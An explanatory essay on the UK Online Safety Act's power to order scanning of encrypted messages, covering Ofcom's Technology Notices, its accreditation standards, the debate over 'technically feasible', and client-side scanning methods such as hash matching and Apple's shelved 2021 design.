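# Legal duties that arrive before the technology: the UK's power to order scanning of encrypted messages, and what it offers AI safety law

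## What does the Online Safety Act let the regulator demand of encrypted messaging services?

The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers illegal and harmful material online. It received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, and Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, enforces it. The Act's core duties require search engines, and services where users can encounter what other users post or send, to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Sections 121 to 128 also let Ofcom order one named company to look for child sexual abuse material or terrorist content with technology that Ofcom specifies. These sections contain no exemption for messaging services whose operators cannot read the messages. It is disputed whether such a company could comply without weakening its encryption, and ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would use the power on encrypted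 services only when this was "technically feasible".

### One message, from phone to phone

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and the company carrying it cannot. Suppose Alice sends Bob a photograph. When each of them installed the app, their phone generated a secret number, which never leaves the phone, and used it to calculate a public number, which the company gives to anyone who wants to message them. Each phone combines its own secret number with the other's public number. Both get the same result, which is the key used to encrypt and decrypt the photograph.

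An example with small numbers shows how this works. The numbers 5 and 23 are public. Alice's phone picks 7 as its secret, raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is 17. Bob's phone picks 3, does the same and publishes 10. Alice's phone then raises Bob's 10 to the 7th power and takes the remainder on division by 23, while Bob's phone does the same with Alice's 17 raised to the 3rd power. Both get 14. The company's server has 5, 23, 17 and 10, but to get 14 it would have to work backwards to one of the secrets. Anyone could do that by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody has a practical way to do it with numbers as large as those real apps use.

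Alice's phone scrambles the photograph with the key and sends it off. The server sees who is writing to whom, when, and roughly how much, along with a block of what looks like noise. It holds the block until Bob's phone is online and passes it on, and Bob's phone unscrambles it. (Real apps keep changing the key and add other protections, but the outline is the same.)

Companies usually find known abuse images by hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of images that people have already identified as illegal. An ordinary service can do this on its server, which handles the image itself. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the server handles only encrypted data, and the same photograph sent twice produces different data, so the fingerprints would not match. The company can't decrypt the images because it doesn't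 have the key. It could get the key by deceiving users, for instance by giving Alice's phone the company's public number in place of Bob's, but then the service would no longer be end-to-end encrypted. The remaining option is client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption, and most of the argument is about this method.

### Two kinds of order

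Ofcom normally tells companies how to meet their duties through codes of practice, and its codes already recommend hash matching on public posts for certain services. But according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), the Act does not allow a code to recommend technology that analyses what users communicate privately. Section 121 has no such restriction for CSEA content, the Act's term for content that amounts to a child sexual exploitation or abuse offence. This includes abuse imagery (CSAM), links to that imagery, and manuals for abusers.

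Ofcom calls an order under section 121 a Technology Notice. The notice can require a company either to use accredited technology (a use notice, for short) or to use its "best endeavours to develop or source" technology for the same purpose (a development notice).

Under a use notice, the company must use the technology to identify CSEA content and take it down swiftly, or to prevent people from encountering it, whether users sent it publicly or privately. The company may use human moderators alongside the technology. For terrorism content, the power covers only what users communicate publicly. To decide whether content is public, Ofcom must consider how many people in the UK can access it, what restrictions apply to access and how easily people can forward it. A huge open group on a messaging app could therefore conceivably count as public, though a chat between two people presumably would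 not.

Accredited technology is a detection product that Ofcom, or a body it appoints, has found to meet the government's minimum standards of accuracy, which ministers published in September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Cyacomb, a company that makes detection tools, argued that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general instead of each tool that uses it. Ofcom rejected this in a later annex to its accreditation statement, partly because the Act refers to a "kind of" technology elsewhere but not in section 121. Ofcom also states in the annex that accreditation does not cover the risks a product poses in a particular setting, such as an encrypted service. It will assess those risks when it considers a notice to a particular provider, so a product can be accredited before Ofcom has assessed whether it is safe to put inside an encrypted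 messenger.

This part of the Act does not use the word "encryption", but under section 125(5) a use notice also requires the company to change the "design or operation" of its service wherever the technology could not otherwise work effectively. If encryption is the only thing stopping a scanner from working, the natural reading is that the company may have to change it. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) describe the required changes more mildly, as "proportionate alterations". The word "proportionate" is not in the subsection, and explanatory notes are an aid to reading an Act rather than part of it. The difference may be small in practice, though, because Ofcom may only issue a notice that is proportionate.

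The campaign group Index on Censorship argues in *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) that notices would in effect end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the UK and would breach human rights law. Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn, academics who answered Ofcom's consultation on its draft guidance, wanted the guidance to state that a notice will not require a company to remove or weaken end-to-end encryption. They thought the government had intended this all along, but the draft did not make it explicit.

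A use notice can last for up to 36 months under section 125(7), counted from the end of the period the company is given to comply. Before the notice expires, Ofcom must review how far, and how effectively, the company has used the technology. Ofcom may then consult the company and issue a further notice if it still considers one necessary and proportionate, so the requirement can last longer than 36 months.

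A development notice can concern only CSEA content. It requires the company to use "best endeavours", a phrase familiar from English contract law that means a demanding obligation to try, but not to succeed. The notice lists the steps the company must take, with a reasonable deadline for each. In setting the deadlines, Ofcom must consider the company's size and capacity and, under section 125(9)(b), "the state of development of technology" capable of doing the job. The technology's maturity therefore affects how long the company gets, but not whether Ofcom may issue the notice.

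Ofcom wrote in its draft guidance, *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism and/or CSEA content* (2024), that it was more likely to consider a development notice where a use notice was not an option, for example because no relevant accredited product existed or none could feasibly run on the service.

### What Ofcom must do first

Ofcom can use section 121 without suspecting a company of breaking its other duties, but it must follow a procedure. It first appoints an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person", to report on whether to give a notice and what the notice might demand. Ofcom then sends the company a warning notice that summarises the report, describes the technology or development steps Ofcom is considering requiring, and gives the company a period to respond. Under the final guidance of May 2026, the company also receives the expert's full report at this point, according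 to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026). Ofcom can issue the notice itself only after the response period ends, and the company can appeal.

Ofcom can issue any notice only if it considers it "necessary and proportionate". Section 124 lists what it must weigh: the kind of service, its functions and its users, how prevalent the illegal content is and how far it spreads, how severe the harm is, what the company already does about it, and the expert's report. For a use notice, Ofcom must also consider interference with lawful free expression, the risk of a breach of privacy law, the effect on journalism and journalists' sources, and whether a less intrusive measure would significantly reduce the content.

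Section 124(4) takes those last four matters off the mandatory list for a development notice. This is logical drafting, because all four concern "the specified technology", and when Ofcom tells a company to develop something new there is nothing yet to specify. But Ofcom could then require a company to work on a scanner for private messages without section 124 obliging Ofcom to consider whether anyone could lawfully use it. In its draft guidance Ofcom said it would "typically expect" to consider these matters anyway, on the information it had at the time, and the Human Rights Act 1998 binds it in any case. Ofcom therefore still can't ignore privacy, but the detailed test comes later, once the company has built something and Ofcom is thinking of ordering its use.

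That later order needs its own justification. The *Explanatory Notes* confirm that Ofcom can require the use of a technology, including one that a company developed under a notice, only after it has passed accreditation. All the privacy and expression factors also apply to a use notice. But under section 126, Ofcom can follow its review of one notice with a further notice that imposes different requirements, and the Act does not require a second expert report or a second warning for further notices. On that wording, Ofcom could follow an order to develop technology with an order to use it, without repeating either step. The final guidance does set out a procedure for ordering the deployment of newly developed technology, as A&O Shearman note, and confirms that Ofcom will not compel a company to share what it builds with other providers.

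### A power, not a postponed duty

The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom the power to impose a scanning obligation on messaging companies, one company at a time. Under section 121, Ofcom "may give a notice", and the provisions on notices have been in force since 10 January 2024. The Act is often wrongly described as a duty to scan encrypted messages that Parliament passed and then suspended until the technology catches up. This mistake affects what anyone can learn from the Act. A duty would have put any company that ignored it in breach from the day it took effect, but under this power no company can be in breach until Ofcom gives it a notice.

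Ofcom could not use the power at first because the preparations were incomplete. Section 128 requires an annual report, laid before Parliament, on how Ofcom has exercised these functions and on technology that meets the accuracy standards or is on its way to meeting them. The first was Ofcom's *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2025). In the second, which covers 2025, Ofcom (2026) described this part of the regime as "not active" because the government had not yet published any standards, so Ofcom could not assess whether any technology met them. The government has since published the standards, but Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom had still not announced an accredited tool in mid-November.

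The condition that scanning be "technically feasible" comes from ministers and Ofcom's guidance, not from sections 121 to 128, which govern the notices. The Act does mention feasibility elsewhere, telling Ofcom to have regard to the principle that measures in its codes of practice must be technically feasible. For notices, Ofcom says it will consider feasibility "although not required to under the Act". Section 127 obliges Ofcom to have regard to its own guidance, but Ofcom can revise that guidance after consulting the Information Commissioner, without going back to Parliament. No company would have to install even a perfect scanner until Ofcom had accredited it, gone through the procedure and decided to act. Ofcom can, however, order a company to try to develop a scanner even if nobody ever succeeds.

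A deferral clause is any rule or official assurance that an obligation will not take effect until the means of complying exist. The ministers' 2023 statement is a weak form of one. A technology-forcing law sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, in order to make someone invent the means. The development notice does this only in part. It imposes a development duty, which is an obligation to work towards a missing technology, separate from the obligation to use it. A company that takes every required step and still fails to develop the technology has complied.

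Legislators face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. They would like AI oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, correct it and stop it, and AI verification, which is an outsider's ability to check a claim about an AI system or its training without trusting the developer. Nobody can yet fully deliver either. Can a law sensibly require them before anyone can provide them? If so, should the duty apply only once the means exist, or should the law order someone to build them?

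## Who decides when scanning is technically feasible, and has that point been reached?

Ofcom decides whether scanning is technically feasible, one service at a time, and it has not yet announced that scanning is feasible on any encrypted service. It has announced no accredited tool, and there is no public sign of a Technology Notice of either kind. Whether the point has been reached also depends on which of at least three possible meanings "technically feasible" has. The ministers who used the phrase never clearly chose between them.

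### The promise of September 2023

While the bill was still in Parliament, WhatsApp, Signal, Threema and other encrypted services called for changes to it. Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill* reports their warning that tech companies would have to leave the UK if the law required them to weaken encryption. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said Signal would leave the UK. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said it would rather be blocked in the UK than weaken its encryption, and that about 98% of its users lived in other countries. A weaker British version would also have affected people abroad who write to British users, because the security of their messages depends on both phones.

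The government's first concession was a procedural amendment requiring Ofcom to obtain a skilled person's report before issuing a notice. Open Rights Group's *Disappointment as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats*, a campaigners' account of an earlier House of Lords debate, reports that ministers had a "standard answer" on encryption. They said that the bill did not require anyone to break end-to-end encryption, and that Ofcom would use the power on an encrypted service only when this was "technically feasible". When Baroness Fox asked for a written explanation of why the experts were wrong, the minister said the written answer would be the same.

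The bill had its third reading in the Lords on 6 September (Bernard, 2023, *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages*). Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a junior minister, told peers that Ofcom could issue a notice "only where technically feasible" and where the technology had been "accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy". If no technology met these requirements, Ofcom could not order a company to use any. He said this was why Ofcom could also order companies to try to develop or source something new.

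Some newspapers reported that the government had backed down. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted soon afterwards that others had criticised those reports. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the government had not changed the bill. She was right about the text, since the clause on notices stayed the same, and Parkinson's assurance repeated what ministers had been saying for months. But he had now given it during the bill's last stage in the Lords, in terms that a company could quote later. When the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, answered Ofcom's consultation, it cited a statement by Parkinson to support the view that Ofcom could not use the power unless a technically feasible measure existed. It also said it still believed that Ofcom could not issue notices against end-to-end encrypted services at all.

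Parkinson's statement might not count for much in court. Judges work from the words of an Act, and since *Pepper v Hart* (1992) they have generally consulted a minister's words in Parliament only where the Act is unclear and the minister was clear. They are even more reluctant when the question is the scope of a discretionary power. In the *Spath Holme* case (2000), Lord Bingham thought that a ministerial statement on that question should count only if it categorically assured Parliament that the power would not be used in a given situation. He considered such an assurance improbable. Parkinson came fairly close to giving one, but a court that admitted his statement would still have to work out what he meant by "technically feasible", which he did not define.

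### Three years of preparation

Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards and its draft guidance from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025 (Ofcom, *Consultation*, 2024). It received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through an Open Rights Group campaign supporting end-to-end encryption. Ofcom took no view in the consultation on whether any technology could find illegal content in an encrypted environment.

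Ofcom still took no position on feasibility on 8 May 2026, when it sent its advice on the standards to the government and published its final guidance. Several respondents had complained about the limits of the detection tools on the market. Ofcom replied in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) that suitable technology "may not currently exist", and that it did not need to reach a view at this stage. This is a little surprising in a document about certifying such technology, but it is consistent with the Act, which requires Ofcom to judge feasibility only when it is considering a notice.

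The government published the standards on 4 September 2026, nearly three years after the Act received Royal Assent, but there was still no working scheme for applying them. Ofcom had told Parliament in its February report that it could consider an accreditation scheme only once the standards were published. In May it had not decided whether to assess tools itself or appoint someone else, and the application form and questions in its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) were only illustrative.

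The lack of an accredited tool in mid-November, when Martin reported it, is very weak evidence that good tools don't exist. Ten weeks is not long to set up a scheme, invite applications and assess them. Accreditation is also voluntary, so a tool could work well and never be accredited because its owner didn't apply.

A development notice requires a company to aim for technology that meets the standards, so it depends on published standards but not on an accredited product. In principle, Ofcom has been able to begin the process of issuing such a notice since September.

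### How a tool would pass

The scoring rules below come from Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), the draft standards it sent to the government in May. Under section 125(13) of the Act, the Secretary of State decides the final text and must take Ofcom's advice first, but does not have to follow it. Ministers could therefore have altered the figures before September.

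The draft sets up an audit of documents. A developer answers questions about its tool and supplies evidence, and an assessor gives each answer one of three grades:

- 5 if the evidence is robust and comprehensive
- 1 if there is evidence but it has notable limitations
- 0 if the evidence is missing or too weak for a 1, or appears to be misleading or inaccurate

The questions are grouped into Objectives, such as "Dataset Quality", and the Objectives into four Principles: Technical Performance, Fairness, Robustness and Maintainability. To score an Objective, the assessor adds up its grades, divides by the highest possible total and multiplies by 100. The assessor scores a Principle the same way, using all the questions under it, so Objectives with more questions count for more.

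A tool must score at least 80 on the Performance Metrics Objective, which covers how well the developer has measured its detection. It must score at least 40 on every other Objective and at least 60 on each Principle. There is also an overall score, which must reach 60 too:

Overall = 0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M

The letters stand for the scores on the four Principles, in the order above.

These thresholds are easier to judge as shares of good answers. Suppose a fraction p of the answers earn a 5 and the rest earn a 1. The score is then 100 × (5p + (1 − p)) ÷ 5, or 20 + 80p. To score 80, three quarters of the answers must earn a 5. The share is half for a score of 60 and a quarter for a score of 40.

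Suppose, for simplicity, that each Principle has ten questions. An imaginary tool earns eight 5s and two 1s on Technical Performance, which makes 42 out of 50, or 84 out of 100. On the other three Principles it earns five 5s and five 1s each, which makes 30 out of 50, or 60 out of 100. Its weighted overall score is 25.2 + 18 + 18 + 6 = 67.2. The tool passes if no Objective falls below its own threshold, even though half of its developer's evidence on fairness, robustness and maintenance has notable limitations.

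The overall score doesn't affect whether a tool passes, in this case or any other. It is a weighted average of the four Principle scores, with weights that add up to 1, so a tool that scores at least 60 on each Principle must also score at least 60 overall. The weights therefore can't change a result, although they appear to reflect a decision about which Principles matter most.

The Fairness Principle has a larger gap. Some developers build their tools without access to the underlying data, which is understandable when the data is images of child abuse. If a developer gives a good reason for having no evidence on bias or on how the data was processed, the assessor leaves those two Objectives out of the calculation. The only remaining Objective is whether Ofcom and likely customers can understand how the tool reaches its decisions. A tool could therefore, in theory, pass on fairness with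 no evidence that it treats different groups of people alike.

The draft also sets no maximum false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags. Developers must measure and report the rate, and must have used their results to decide that the tool suits the environment they designed it for. But assessors grade the strength of the evidence, so a developer with thorough tests could earn a 5 whether they show that its tool wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand or one in a million. An assessor could presumably still mark down a tool with an absurdly high rate, on the ground that the results don't show it to be suitable.

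There is a case for accrediting tools without setting a maximum error rate. The same error rate matters far more on a service that carries billions of family photographs than on a small forum with a history of abuse, and the assessor does not know where the tool will be used. Ofcom says it will look at the false positive rate again when it considers a notice to a particular company. However, "accredited" then means much less than it seems to. If a minister says that Ofcom will only ever require accredited technology, the public still does not know how often that technology may be wrong.

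### Why nobody has to test the tool independently

In its consultation, Ofcom had raised the possibility of a second stage, independent performance testing. Ofcom or another body would have run all tools of the same type on the same data. Ofcom dropped the idea in May, and MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported this as a rejection of mandatory independent testing.

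Part of the reason was cost, to Ofcom and to developers. Ofcom also feared that a more expensive and complex process would deter applicants. Because the scheme is voluntary, that could leave a company that received a notice with only one or two accredited products to choose from. The test data would also be hard to assemble, because it would probably have to include real abuse images, which few bodies can lawfully hold.

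Still, Ofcom's own reasoning elsewhere in Annex 7 supports independent tests. Some respondents wanted it to name the datasets developers must use to test their own tools. Ofcom declined, partly because it would have no straightforward way to know whether the reported tests had been "conducted honestly", or whether developers had processed the data to make the results look better. The same doubt applies to the figures that developers will submit under the audit. A score of zero for misleading evidence is some deterrent, but only if the assessor notices that the evidence is misleading. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime, suggested that testing every tool on the same data, including real abuse images, could help to build trust.

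Ofcom's guidance commits it to consider, but not to require, independent compatibility testing on the particular service before it issues a notice. For a messaging company, this testing would be more informative than a general benchmark because it would show how the tool works inside the company's own app.

### An accredited tool may never have met encryption

Accreditation does not assess a tool in a particular setting, but auditors ask for evidence about the environments the tool was designed for. The developer of a phone scanner would have to show that it runs reliably on phones, while the developer of a server-side scanner could win accreditation without having tried it on an encrypted service.

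One respondent wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any technology that would undermine end-to-end encryption. X, the social network, said that accrediting any technology for end-to-end encrypted services was inappropriate, because nobody could scan them for specific content without compromising the encryption. The Open Rights Group's supporters wanted the assessment to cover the new risks that a scanner creates. They and others also mentioned hash inversion, in which an attacker partly reconstructs an image from its fingerprint. This would be especially harmful if everyone's phone held fingerprints of child abuse images.

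Ofcom did not rule out any type of technology, because the Act does not limit the types it may accredit. REPHRAIN, a British research centre, took a different approach. Its framework for evaluating abuse-detection tools in encrypted environments included a formal human rights impact assessment, tied to the setting in which the tool would run. Ofcom agrees that such an assessment is necessary, but will make it only when it considers a notice and knows which service, tool and content are involved.

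This order of work is defensible, because it makes little sense to study how a scanner would affect WhatsApp before anyone has shown that the scanner can recognise an abuse image. But it carries a political risk. Once Ofcom has accredited a product, campaigners and ministers will be able to say that approved technology exists, and messaging companies will have to explain why accreditation does not settle whether scanning is feasible. Ofcom has tried to prevent this by stating that accreditation is not an endorsement, and the draft standards contain the same warning.

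### Three meanings of "feasible"

For software that matches photographs against a list of known abuse images, "scanning is technically feasible" could mean three things. It could mean that the software finds the listed images and rarely flags others. It could mean that the software does this on a given service, for instance inside a messaging app on a cheap five-year-old phone. Or it could mean that the software does this on that service without weakening the encryption.

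Accreditation deals only with whether the software works. Martin reports that in November Ofcom expressed "a high degree of confidence" in tools that detect abuse images, but in no other detection tools.

Ofcom uses "technical feasibility" to mean whether the software works on a given service. According to A&O Shearman, Ofcom's final guidance commits it to assess in every case whether compliance is technically feasible for the company concerned. Much of the evidence will presumably come from the skilled person's report. A company that disagrees with Ofcom can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review. It would therefore consider mainly whether Ofcom had reached its decision lawfully, and would not decide the engineering question afresh.

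Ofcom set its test for technical feasibility at a level that scanning might well meet. Its draft guidance of December 2024 allowed it to call a solution feasible even if the company would have to redesign its service to accommodate it. A&O Shearman's summary of the final version mentions no exemption for redesigns that would weaken encryption, though a short summary could have left one out. The other evidence suggests that Ofcom kept its position. Section 125(5) already obliges a company under a use notice to change the design of its service where necessary, and in November Ofcom took a similar approach to design changes in its codes. Scanning may have met this test for years. In 2021 Apple announced a system for checking images on users' own devices, which it shelved the following year after criticism.

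The remaining question, and the one the messaging companies care about, is whether scanning can leave the encryption as strong as before. There is no separate test for this, so Ofcom will have to consider it as one factor among several under other headings, such as privacy law, human rights and proportionality. The Act does not include suitable wording that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed in an amendment printed in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*. The amendment would have required measures only so far as they were feasible "without making fundamental changes to the nature of the service", and it gave removing or weakening end-to-end encryption as an example of such a change. It concerned companies' general duties and not the notices, but the same wording would have suited the notices too.

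Parkinson must have meant more by "technically feasible" than that the software works, because he listed feasibility and accreditation as separate conditions. The evidence is mixed on whether he also meant that scanning would have to leave encryption intact. Ministers used the phrase alongside assurances that the bill did not require anyone to break encryption, and a company could reasonably take the two together as a promise that encryption would be preserved. Shurson and colleagues thought that this had been the government's intention. But ministers did not put the promise into the bill, and Donelan's insistence that nothing had changed fits better with the weaker meaning. The vagueness probably suited both sides, because the companies could stay in Britain without appearing to back down and the government could tell children's charities that the power remained.

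Security researchers argue that any scanner on a user's phone weakens the protection encryption gives. If they are right, and "feasible" means leaving encryption intact, Ofcom can never order scanning on an encrypted service, however accurate the tools become. Under Ofcom's interpretation, it could find scanning feasible as soon as it had an accredited tool and a service able to run it, leaving only proportionality to argue about.

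### The November codes

Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November 2026, sets out new measures for its codes of practice. Large platforms will have to use tools that detect abuse images, including previously unidentified ones, but only in content shared publicly. If Parliament approves, the measures will take effect in February 2027. Campaigners had also asked for client-side scanning, but Ofcom left it out and said that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices".

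This is not a finding that client-side scanning is still infeasible, since the Act does not let the codes recommend scanning private messages in any case. Ofcom also did not rule out client-side scanning in the future, and left the matter to section 121. The remark about devices is harder to reconcile with that, because a client-side scanner runs on a device by definition. Ofcom was probably distinguishing the phone from the app. It has no power over a phone's maker as such, but a messaging app is part of a regulated service, and section 121 lets Ofcom require changes to how that service works.

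The new measures let platforms assess encrypted chats without anyone reading the messages. Martin reports that a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms supported by a British police report. Ofcom still conceded that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy", since a platform could act against everyone in a group because of its name or picture.

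The measures also contain an exception where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, although high costs or the need for design changes are not enough by themselves. This is close to the protection that the messaging companies wanted in 2023, but it covers only the codes, which don't reach the content of private messages. Notices do reach that content, and sections 121 to 128 contain no such exception for them. A messaging company that received a use notice could still argue that scanning would compromise its users' security, but Ofcom would weigh that argument against the harm to children and could decide that the harm mattered more.

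## Can encrypted messages be scanned without weakening the encryption?

Phones have for years been able to check a photograph before encrypting it, which leaves the encryption itself unchanged. But people use end-to-end encryption so that only the recipient learns what they sent, and a scanner defeats that purpose whenever it reports what it finds. Better engineering could make the reports more accurate and less revealing to the people who run the system, but every report would still tell someone else something about a private message.

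### Known images

Photographs change slightly as they pass between apps, which resize and compress them. Hash matching therefore usually uses perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay almost the same when an image changes a little. PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, turns any image into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The software counts the positions where two images' strings differ and declares a match if the count is below a chosen threshold. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, cite earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than a tenth of the string, or about 25 positions in PDQ. Most pairs of unrelated images differ in more than three tenths, or about 77 positions. The threshold has to fall between these two figures, and a higher one catches more altered copies but also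 flags more innocent pictures.

This method finds only copies of listed images. If Alice's phone does the matching, what other people learn depends on what the phone does after a match. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. The phone receives the list of fingerprints in a software update and checks each image against it. It probably sends suspicious images to a server for a second automated check. A human reviewer may then look at them, and the company may tell the police. The company, the reviewer and the police could all see a picture that Alice meant only for Bob.

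In a milder design, the phone blocks the picture or prompts Alice to reconsider, without notifying anyone else. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, urged Ofcom to encourage this kind of blocking on encrypted services. Blocking protects the victim from further circulation of the image, but by itself gives the police no leads.

### New images and conversations

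To find an abuse image that nobody has listed, a company needs a classifier, which is software trained on examples to tell abuse images from others. Classifiers can also look for signs of grooming in text. Their results are only estimates, so a careful company would want a person to look at each flagged picture before reporting anyone. The pictures that classifiers flag by mistake are also likely to be more private than those that hash matching does, because the innocent pictures that most resemble child abuse images include family photographs of children in the bath. Even a correctly flagged picture may be a nude that one teenager willingly sent another in exchange for one back. Those pictures are illegal, but the teenagers need very different treatment from an adult abuser.

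Abelson and colleagues add that a classifier is easier to steal when it is on everyone's phone. A thief might recover some of the training data, which here would include images of abuse.

A classifier can warn a user about a conversation without reporting it to anyone else. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, propose a language model that runs entirely on a child's phone and looks for signs of grooming. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the app warns the child and suggests reporting it, and a moderator sees the messages only if the child agrees. Apple already offers a similar feature, which blurs nude images in messages to children and warns them without notifying Apple. These tools depend on the child's cooperation, so they can't detect two abusers exchanging pictures.

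### Computing on encrypted data

A company's server can't scan messages that have ordinary end-to-end encryption, but homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy example, Alice's phone hides 3 by adding a secret 10, and hides 4 by adding a secret 20. The server adds 13 and 24 and returns 37. The phone subtracts the two secrets, which total 30, and gets 7, which the server never sees.

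*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) applies a far more elaborate version to perceptual hashes. The user's device computes an image's hash and encrypts each bit separately. The server counts the differences between that hash and every entry in an encrypted database, and produces an encrypted yes or no for each entry. The method is designed to trace AI-generated images but could in principle look for abuse images. The server would learn nothing from the comparison itself, and the user would never see the database.

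This is still client-side scanning, because the phone has to compute the fingerprint from the unencrypted photograph. Someone has to decrypt the answer before anyone can act on it, and that person learns whether Alice's picture matched. The method also requires a lot of computation. With a list of a million PDQ fingerprints, the server would have to compare 256 million encrypted bits for every photograph.

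A company could instead scan messages inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a server's processor designed to stop even the server's owner from reading the data it handles. Alice's phone would check a signed statement of which program the enclave was running, then send it the photograph. The enclave would report only whether it had flagged the photograph. It could run a much larger classifier than a phone can, and the list would stay off users' devices. But the enclave could read the photograph, so the service would no longer be end-to-end encrypted in the usual sense. Alice would also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips.

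### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a service carries a billion items a day, of which 100 are illegal. A scanner that detects 90% of the illegal items and wrongly flags one in a million innocent ones would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones a day. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of items that are illegal, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

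Share of flags that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the false-flag rate and on how common illegal items are. With one false flag per hundred million innocent items, 90% of the flags would be right. With one per thousand, a respectable rate for many classifiers, there would be about a million false flags a day, and only about one flag in 11,000 would be right. If illegal items were a hundred times more common than in the original example, 90% of the flags would be right even with one false flag per million innocent items. Nobody can measure how common illegal items are on an encrypted service by looking at the messages, so it is hard to know in advance whether a scanner is good enough.

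Ofcom accepts that most of the material detectors scan will be harmless. The National Crime Agency wanted test data with an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal content, but Ofcom did not require one in its advice on the standards.

Large companies could easily review 1,090 flags a day. Facebook had 15,000 moderators in 2021, according to Abelson and colleagues. A second automated check might also remove most of the mistaken flags, if it didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. But without that check, strangers would look at about 365,000 innocent private items a year.

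### Apple's attempt

In August 2021 Apple became the first company to propose a concrete design for client-side scanning. The plan covered photographs that users were about to back up to iCloud, Apple's storage service, but not messages. Users could avoid the scan by turning off the backup.

The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photograph with a perceptual hash called NeuralHash and compare it with a list of known abuse images, which Apple had scrambled so that users couldn't read it. The phone would then upload an encrypted record of the result, which at first neither the user nor Apple could read. Each matching record would contain a piece of a key, and Apple would need about thirty pieces to open any of the matching records. Similarly, it takes two points to determine a straight line, because a line through one point can have any slope. Once an account passed the threshold, a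 reviewer would look at copies of the matching pictures before Apple reported anyone.

The threshold protects well against accidental false matches. If one innocent photograph in a million matches by chance, someone with 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of a single false match and practically no chance of reaching a threshold of thirty. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if someone deliberately sent a victim pictures made to trigger the scanner. The threshold also suits a photo library better than a messaging app, because it would let the first 29 abuse images through, and a regulator might reasonably want to stop the first.

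Apple paused the plan within weeks and, Martin reports, quietly shelved it in 2022. Abelson and colleagues thought that Apple had used some of the best people in security and cryptography and still hadn't produced a trustworthy system. Apple later accepted part of the critics' argument. In 2023 its head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, told a campaign group that scanning private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance.

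### Tests of the fingerprints

Offenders will try to evade a scanner, so perceptual hashes need to withstand deliberate changes to an image. In a peer-reviewed study, *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022) altered images while keeping their visible content, and more than 99.9% escaped detection. Looser matching would make evasion harder, but they estimated that it would probably mean flagging and decrypting more than a billion images a day.

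Madden and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about three widely used hashes, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They argued that earlier studies had given attackers unrealistic freedom, so they limited how much attackers could change an image and how many attempts they could make. Under those limits, no attack made an image match a chosen fingerprint, which should somewhat reassure people worried about being framed. Attempts to reconstruct pictures from their fingerprints mostly failed, and even the better reconstructions of faces were unrecognisable.

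Their results on evasion were more mixed than their conclusion suggests. One of the three hashes resisted almost every attempt, but the strongest attack evaded a second hash most of the time until the researchers added a defence. They used only 100 images for these tests and assumed that attackers couldn't inspect the software. That assumption is more realistic for a company's server than for a phone, which the attacker may own.

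The engineering is still improving. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a defence that makes hashes based on neural networks harder to evade and doesn't require redesigning or retraining the networks. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a broader review, says human checks are still important when the stakes are high, because two different images can have the same hash. It also warns that people can tamper with hashing software that runs on their own devices.

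### The government's prototypes

In September 2021 the UK government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund, which gave five projects £85,000 each to build prototypes in five months. The fund's *Delivery and impact* describes the aim as showing that companies could detect abuse images in end-to-end encrypted environments while protecting users' privacy. The research centre REPHRAIN assessed the results.

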